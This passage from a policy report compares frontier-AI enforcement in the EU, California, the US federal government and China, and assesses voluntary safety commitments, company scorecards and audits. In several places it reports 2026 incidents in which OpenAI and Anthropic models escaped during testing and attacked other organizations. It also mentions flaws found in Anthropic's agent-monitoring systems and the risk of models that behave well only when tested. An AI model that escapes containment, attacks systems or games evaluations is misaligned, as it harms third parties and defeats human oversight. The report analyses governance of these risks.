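The staffing is more worrying. Stan reports that the unit with the new powers had 36 people in July, and Christoph cites a study that recommended at least 160 by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and there are channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

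The case may also expose a gap in the law. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Stanciuc's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. If that argument fails, the EU will have no power over the stage of development at which both incidents happened. The exemption was there to read in the Act, but its importance became obvious only after an incident.

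### California's investigation of OpenAI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the state appears not to have fined anyone under it. The law came closest to a test in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026), and ambiguous wording makes a framework harder to violate.

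The state has moved faster on the Hugging Face hack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

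The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that isn't specific to AI, so a club that counted only cases under AI statutes could miss this one.

The lawsuit is still probably the best evidence in California's favour, because the state is suing one of its own most important companies. Regulators find it easier to be strict with foreign companies. The EU's best-known cases so far concern two American companies, so it is unclear how it would treat a European developer after a similar incident.

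### American control without a published rule

A club that read only the federal rules would make the opposite error, because the government exercises more control than the rules describe. Both main provisions of the June executive order on frontier models use the word "voluntary", and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, as Just Security notes. A technical-compliance rating would therefore have to be low.

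Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June kept Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until 1 July. Later in June, according to PYMNTS, the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

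A comparison of powers with actions almost reverses the ranking of the three regimes:

| | Powers in AI rules | Strongest known action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover; withdrawal of models | Formal requests for information |
| California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Lawsuit against OpenAI, brought as a public nuisance case |
| US federal government | Voluntary framework | Forced withdrawal of two models for nearly three weeks |

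This does not make the American federal regime the safest of the three. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized its framework in August but did not publish it. A campaign group is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Because the framework is unpublished, developers cannot prepare for its tests and foreign governments cannot judge whether those tests are any good.

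The purpose of the intervention also matters. Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A government that bars foreigners from a powerful model is protecting itself rather than the people it bars. The order proves to other club members, whose own citizens lost access, that Washington can stop a developer within days, but not that it would do so for their sake. A club would want to know what, if anything, Anthropic had to change before the models came back.

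### Too few cases to count

Suppose a country has three frontier developers and its regulator inspects each once a year. Three years would produce nine inspections, too small a sample for either FATF's approach or the Paris MoU's to work. The Paris MoU does not rank a flag with fewer than 30 inspections, and under its formula a flag needs about 50 without a single detention to reach the White List. The AI regulator would need almost 17 years to carry out 50 inspections, and by then the early ones would concern models no longer in use.

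A few cases can still be informative, and a punished breach is more informative than an unpunished one. Suppose a vigilant regulator punishes half of all serious breaches and a lax one punishes a tenth, and the club initially considers an applicant's regulator equally likely to be either. If the club then learns of one serious breach that went unpunished, the chance that the regulator is lax rises from 50 percent to 64 percent. If the regulator punished the breach, the chance that it is vigilant rises to 83 percent. The club would need to learn of four unpunished breaches to be about 91 percent sure that the regulator is lax, and few countries will have four that outsiders know about.

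These numbers hold only if the club hears of breaches independently of the regulator. In practice, a lax regulator also finds fewer breaches and publishes less, so its record will often be empty. For a regime less than a year old, an empty record should leave the club about as uncertain as before.

Smaller incidents are a more useful measure of enforcement than catastrophes, which are rare and which the club exists to prevent. An incident is especially useful when several regimes have to respond to it. The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, is the first good example. California had opened a formal investigation by August and filed a lawsuit in November, while the EU sent specific questions in October and had not opened a formal case by early December. California had the advantage that OpenAI is based there, and its fast lawsuit may turn out to be weak, but both regulators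 were responding to the same facts.

### Evidence from process

If there are too few outcomes to count, a club would have to examine how the regulator works. The most revealing evidence is probably the file on an ordinary release. The club could pick three recent models at random and ask for a record of everything the regulator did about each: when it first heard of the model, whether its staff tested it, what changes they asked the developer to make, and whether the developer made them before launch. Random selection matters because any agency can assemble one impressive file. If the regulator has never asked for a change, either the developers are unusually careful or the review is a formality, and the test reports in the files should help the club tell which.

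The club could test a country's incident reporting by listing every incident that journalists or researchers have reported there and asking when the regulator learned of each one, and from whom. If the regulator regularly learns of incidents from company blogs, the reporting system doesn't work, whatever deadline the statute sets.

A club should examine enforcement staff individually. Hirst and Hossain note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A club should ask whether such people have started work, whether they can run tests without the developer's help, and who can overrule them when they object to a release.

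A drill could make up for the small number of real cases. The club could have a developer plant known flaws in test versions of a model, such as a safeguard that fails when a user writes in a rare language, and count how many the regulator's testers find. If they found 14 out of 20, the club could estimate their detection rate at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 46 to 88 percent. That range is wide, but collecting 20 real cases would take many years.

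Process evidence also has problems. Much of it would be confidential, because a file on a frontier model may describe weaknesses that criminals could use, so the club would need inspectors whom the applicant trusted with it. A regulator that knew about a drill in advance could assign its best people to it for a week. Planted flaws are also limited to those that somebody already knows how to make, so testers who found all 20 might still miss a model that had learned to behave well whenever it was being tested.

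## China's filing and generative AI rules as a test case

China's internet regulator should already hold something like the release files a club would want to sample. A company must complete a filing with the regulator before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Neither California nor the EU makes developers wait for officials before releasing a general-purpose model. Whether the Chinese procedure amounts to oversight of frontier safety depends on what officials check, and most of the published evidence concerns unlawful content.

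### From algorithm filing to a security assessment

The procedure grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in a feed. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required a company to file its algorithm if the service has "public-opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". In practice, that covers most services where large numbers of people read or share content. The company states the algorithm's type and purpose, attaches a self-assessment, and drafts a short description for a public register. The filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so it cannot stop a launch. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) lists companion provisions on deepfakes and other synthetic media, in force since January 2023.

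Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, which seven government bodies issued jointly, a public generative AI service needs a security assessment as well as a filing. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that also surveys Chinese law, interprets the rules together as requiring the assessment before the public gets access. A company applies through the CAC's local office and submits its own test results, and officials can question the model themselves. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the firm failed its first review without a clear explanation and took months to pass.

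A product that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a local registration, and 955 products had one by the end of October. Each must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The CAC had counted 1,112 filed services by the end of August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so it completed 133 filings in the next two months, about two a day. It publishes the services that pass but not the number that fail or withdraw, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

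### What the assessment tests

Companies base the assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but *Boiling the Frog* treats it as one that providers must satisfy. It grew out of a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, and the figures in that earlier document show how the tests work:

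| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Some of its questions are about China's political system and history.

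The first bank must cover 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. A question about making a bomb could fall under terrorism or violence, but no category covers a model's ability to help build a pathogen, attack a power grid or evade its developer's control. In the 2024 document, the committee urged providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no questions or pass mark to that advice.

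Adding weapons questions to the bank would not be enough, because the pass marks suit faults that are common and moderately harmful. If a company spread its 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, its model could fail every question on three of them and still score just over 90 percent. The refusal test has a similar weakness. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of the questions it should refuse, and a user rephrases a dangerous request 20 times. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A regulator could accept that risk for offensive stereotypes but not for instructions on making nerve gas.

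### Rules on labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. The CAC has been most active in enforcing these rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes enforcement as having intensified, largely because of the labelling rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports labelling sanctions against ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI.

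A 2026 rule covers human-like interactive services, such as AI companions. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. According to a blog at the University of Cologne, providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A club should value the assessment after a technical change, since a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in an upgrade. But the rule mostly addresses emotional dependence and the exploitation of children.

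China has mainly issued guidance on agents. The spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, led the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity response team and the Ministry of State Security to publish warnings early in 2026. In May the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines that call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and would leave final decisions with the user, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Boiling the Frog* describes a mandatory standard for agents that officials have yet to finalize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the binding regime covers data, models and outputs but not agents. This seems a little too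 strong, because an agent offered to the public as a generative AI service would still need an assessment, although no part of that assessment was designed for agents.

The courts have kept to familiar harms too. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance in September 2026 on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI statements.

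### Severe risks in official documents

Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic risk, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 and another body under the CAC have published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 edition warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control and introduced five levels of risk, the highest being "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 recommended measures in that edition, such as being able to roll a model back to an earlier version. Mills reports that the 2026 edition extends to agents and open-source models.

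A commentary on the CAC's website said the aims of the framework's 2025 edition include "the long-term survival of humanity", according to China Daily (2025). But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding regulation, though it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

Binding law has moved more slowly. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, but the amendment created no new obligations for developers, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed national AI laws that cover extreme risks, but the government has not committed to passing one. In November 2026 officials announced plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, but gave no text or timetable, according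 to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

The most detailed Chinese document on frontier risk comes from outside government. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. The original defines red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) applied it to current models, testing abilities such as cyberattack, deception and self-replication. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report under the same title in February 2026. A developer that adopted the framework would have much of what SB 53 requires of a safety framework, but no Chinese regulator requires adoption.

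### The rules against five functions

A club interested in frontier safety would probably want a regime to perform five functions. The table compares what Chinese rules require with public evidence of what happens in practice.

| Function | Requirement in Chinese rules | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing severe risks | Security assessment of public services, with no published test for dangerous capabilities | State-backed testers have added frontier risks to a benchmark but published few results |
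| Reducing severe risks | Measures on content, data and service security; guidance for agents | Visible enforcement mostly concerns labels and content |
| Gate before release | Assessment and filing before a service opens to the mainland public | 1,245 services have passed; refusals are unpublished |
| Reporting incidents | Prompt reports of serious cybersecurity incidents and of unlawful content | No public record of reports about frontier models |
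| Covering internal use and open weights | Interim Measures exclude internal use; no specific safety test before a developer publishes weights | Leading developers publish the weights of very capable models |

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours at most, far sooner than any of the three American state laws requires. But these rules apply to damage to networks and data. If an escaped model hacked another company, the victim would clearly have something to report, but the model's developer might not. TC260's guidelines for grading and responding to generative AI incidents do not explicitly address frontier risks. A club could hardly single China out for these gaps, since Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found few countries with stable incident reporting.

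Internal use is a clearer gap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not internal research and use. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked a company, as OpenAI's did in July, the Interim Measures would not have required anyone to assess it beforehand. California at least requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

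The same limit on scope creates a problem specific to a club, because a Chinese company that sold a model only to customers in club countries would not be serving the mainland public and so would apparently not need the assessment. The EU refuses to credit carbon charges that apply only to exports, and this is the reverse case, a rule that apparently leaves exports out.

Open weights escape the rules for a similar reason, since uploading a file to a foreign website is not running a service in China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a debate about closing this gap. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open models, frontier ones would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive ones would in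 principle stay closed. Another scholar wants to ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesize biological or chemical weapons. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Legislators had not adopted the tiers by August. New AI export controls followed in the autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its analysis of them "not the end of open weight".

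### The case for comparability

A club willing to admit California, which does not require approval before a model is released, would have trouble calling China's rules weaker overall. A Chinese provider must first satisfy officials, who can refuse approval. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the Interim Measures established government oversight and mandatory evaluation before deployment. For a country that fears dangerous models, an approval requirement is arguably worth more than any amount of transparency, because it works before the damage is done.

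Chinese regulators can also stop a service after launch, and they have taken more enforcement actions than regulators in the EU or California. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The sanctions on Jianying and Jimeng AI show that it will act against one of the country's largest technology companies. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from releasing open weights, by legal or other means.

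China could extend this system to severe risks without passing a law, because a standards committee could rewrite the assessment. There are signs that it might. In March 2026, TC260 put Zhou Bowen in charge of a new AI safety working group, which drafts official standards. Zhou directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the voluntary framework. According to AI Safety in China, he called at the group's first meeting for anticipating frontier risks and exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. A month earlier, a think tank under the industry ministry had added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark.

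The political signals are also unusually strong. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of guarding against loss of control of AI, apparently for the first time. Officials who wanted to block a dangerous model could cite him, which matters because Chinese regulators also have orders to help the industry grow. On this view, China has already built the difficult part, an institution that can refuse a powerful company, and needs only a better test.

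### The case against

The better test may be the difficult part. A provincial official can learn to run a content test, which sends a model questions and grades the answers. Finding out whether a model can help an expert attack a hospital network takes specialists, tools, computing power and weeks of trying to draw out the model's best performance. The filing process completes two filings a day and was not designed for this kind of testing. It also appears to put a frontier model through much the same procedure as a small company's customer-service chatbot.

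Some evidence suggests that China's filing process lets serious risks through. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments which found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Whatever review K3 received did not keep it from being released with that weakness. Webster also describes Chinese regulation of hosted services as unusually well developed, especially for political censorship and monitoring. This is consistent with a regime that is strict about political content but permissive about cyber risks.

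Chinese officials may also be less concerned about catastrophic risk than they appear. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* warns that "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it is unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported on a new state-led safety benchmark and named data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The industry ministry's think tank has a broader benchmark, but for early 2026 it published results only on agents that run on users' devices.

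China also has reasons not to restrict open-weight models, which spread Chinese technology abroad and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware. Webster adds that officials may expect American developers, who are about six months ahead, to run into any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. Relying on that lead is reasonable for China, but it doesn't test whether a model is safe. If a dangerous model were published anyway, it could not be recalled, and the club's members would share the harm.

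The strongest objection is that officials may test for severe risks privately. Publishing a list of questions about pathogens would be foolish, and Chinese regulators disclose little about their methods even on harmless subjects. A club should therefore be slow to conclude that the tests don't exist, but it cannot give China credit for tests merely because they might exist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests that China could gain credibility more simply by passing a binding law at least as strong as SB 53.

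### Facts that would settle the question

A club judging by equivalent outcomes would need answers to five questions, and outsiders can make progress on some of them:

- **Do the officials' own tests cover dangerous capabilities?** Anyone can read the national standard, but not the questions that officials use. An outsider could put the same dangerous requests to several filed services and see whether they refuse them as reliably as they refuse political ones. Consistent refusals would be weak evidence for an official test, because a careful company might have trained the model that way anyway.
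- **Has the CAC ever refused or delayed a model because of a severe risk?** One documented case would be worth more than a fourth edition of the framework. The regulator and the developer would know of it, and a developer listed on a stock exchange might have to disclose it.
- **Does a new model behind an existing service need a new review?** The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, although more than a thousand services had filed. Either few upgrades require an amended filing, or the public notices leave them out. Outsiders can compare release dates with each new notice.
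- **Does anyone outside the company examine weights before publication?** In August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented this as its own decision. A delay that a regulator had ordered would be much better evidence about the regime.
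- **Must a developer tell the government about a dangerous model it uses only internally?** The Interim Measures contain no such duty, though officials may have informal ways of finding out. Outsiders have almost no means of checking.

On the public record, a club could credit China with a mandatory check before public release and the power to enforce it, but not with a test for catastrophic risk. The club could settle much of the remaining doubt by asking to read, in confidence, the assessment files for three models of its choice, such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. If the files included serious tests for cyber and biological misuse, and showed that officials had made a developer fix what the tests found, the lack of published criteria would matter much less. If they covered only the 31 content risks, the club could still offer a conditional finding like the CFTC's. It would accept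 the Chinese filing but require a separate test for dangerous capabilities, including for models that a Chinese developer sells only abroad.

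## Voluntary commitments and verified company practice

China has binding rules that appear to leave out the worst risks. Another country might have no frontier AI statute, but developers who test their models thoroughly and hold back the dangerous ones. A club that judges outcomes could not reject that country just for lacking a law, but it would have to find out whether the developers were keeping their commitments and whether they would continue when doing so became expensive.

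### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Among them were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined a few days before the deadline (MLex, 2025).

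The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is strict for a voluntary commitment. A signatory must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, so outsiders should be able to rely on them.

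However, companies can avoid or loosen these commitments in several ways. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It may change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess.

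Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese signatories had not. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A club that accepted signatures as evidence in 2024 would have given both companies credit for a framework that neither had published two years later.

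Companies could also publish something without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025) found just after the deadline that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component. Earlier, at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British testing institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

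### The Chinese commitments and the Paris Call

China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, organized a similar pledge in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research the safety of advanced systems. A 2025 revision added commitments on frontier risks and international cooperation. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the original pledge did not include thresholds or a promise to hold back models that cross them.

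The pledge has had little visible effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Alibaba nor Z.ai has published a safety framework, and both companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. For a club, this finding counts slightly in favour of China's regulators and against treating the pledge as separate evidence.

Signatories to the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, agreed to publish evaluation results in a comparable format. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. The shutdown pledge goes further than China's Interim Measures and perhaps the EU AI Act.

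The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let an outsider test its models could keep this promise by carrying on as before. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. This commitment would require nothing in a country without such standards, which is the case at issue here.

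The Paris Call sets no deadlines or shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta did not sign it.

Published versions of the Paris Call differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both versions call for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch version includes verification. A club that wanted to hold a company to the Paris Call would first have to establish which version the company had agreed to.

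### Scoring companies against their promises

The most thorough study of whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments covers an older set, which the White House obtained from leading companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

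The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three indicators.

A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate document. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a firm with excellent security might withhold details that could help thieves. Some of the companies largely do not develop models, so the promise to guard weights barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did for each promise and whether the promise changed their behaviour. A club interested in stringency would need this information, which the scores do not provide.

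The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index from July 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter controls on AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in six domains. Results for five of the nine show the spread:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
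| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | D | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |

Every company in the table got at least as high a grade for information sharing as for any other domain. This domain partly measures how much a company publishes about itself, so it is the easiest to improve without making any model safer.

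Mistral finished last although the EU has some of the strictest AI law anywhere, while American companies took the first four places and seventh. Home-country law is evidently a poor guide to company practice. But the results also make it harder for a country to claim credit for its developers' good behaviour, because the same country can have both strong and weak performers, as the United States does with Anthropic and xAI. The club could not simply average their results, because if one careless developer releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the others' care does not reduce the harm. A finding about the country would therefore have to depend heavily on its weakest frontier developer.

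A cut-off would cause the same problem here as in a country index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a club that required one would admit Anthropic and exclude OpenAI by 0.02 points. If the six domains count equally, a single reviewer could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's grade one step, such as from C to C+, in three of them. Outsiders can't tell how close this came to happening because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

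Other raters look only at the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve of them. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. An earlier version of the study reported scores between 8 and 35 percent, and found that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would reach only 52 percent. The French nonprofit SaferAI, whose research underlies the study's method, published its own ratings in July 2025. Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

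### Why the scores disagree

OpenAI therefore has 83 percent from one rater, a C from another and 33 percent from a third. All three results can be right because the raters assessed different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had kept its 2023 promises, many of which were easy to keep. For the index, experts judge whether current practice is good enough. SaferAI compares a company's written plan with what a nuclear operator might be expected to have. The raters also rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind in 2025, but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the 2026 index.

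When the raters agree, it may be because they read the same documents. The White House study used only companies' own disclosures, and a rating of frameworks has to start from the frameworks. The index adds a survey, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the previous edition. Survey answers can fill gaps in the public record, but they also come from the companies. The expert panels also overlap with other assessments. Zeng Yi, one of the seven reviewers, co-led the assessment of 24 countries, so a club that consulted both would not get two fully independent opinions.

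The index placed Anthropic and OpenAI first and second and praised OpenAI's broad risk assessment. Both companies then disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that models had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. A company with poor monitoring might never notice such an escape, or might keep quiet about it, so the disclosures don't show that the companies were ranked in the wrong order. The reviewers had also spotted a relevant weakness, and the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving its staff broad access to a model. Still, a club that relied on the top grades would have had little warning of these incidents.

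### What an auditor can find

Someone with access to a developer's internal records can learn things that can't be learned from any scorecard. Test logs show whether and when the developer ran the evaluations it described. Minutes and messages show whether anyone objected to a release and what happened to the objection. Access logs show who could copy the weights.

Anthropic has voluntarily allowed some outside scrutiny. METR has published reviews of the company's reports on sabotage and on automated research, and in March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several novel vulnerabilities. A reader of Anthropic's public documents could not have found them. METR's disclosure is also valuable because, if an auditor publishes only good news, a club cannot tell whether a company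 has no problems or a bad report was suppressed. But METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and a company can stop inviting reviewers if it dislikes their findings.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits. The auditor will mostly compare what the developer did with what it said it would do in its own framework.

Suppose developer A's framework promises ten specified tests before each release and four weeks of access for outside testers, while developer B's promises only "appropriate testing". A runs nine of the ten tests and gives outside testers the full four weeks. B spends an afternoon on a few tests that it considers appropriate. An auditor would have to report a violation by A and might find nothing wrong at B. After a year or two of such audits, A's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less.

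Real frameworks can easily have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the more detailed frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. They asked OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. With that power, leadership could release a model over the group's objections and still comply with the framework, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would have to pass the release.

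A club would thus need to judge the framework and the developer's compliance with it separately, much as FATF rates laws and effectiveness separately. It could grade the framework's content against fixed criteria, such as the 65 in the academic study, and use the audit to establish whether the developer follows it. Access should require passing both tests, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly or ignore a strong one.

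The club would also have to check who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient, and there are so few frontier developers that losing a single client could hurt it badly. That reason would be weaker if the club or a regulator chose the auditor, even if the developer still paid.

### Promises that changed in 2026

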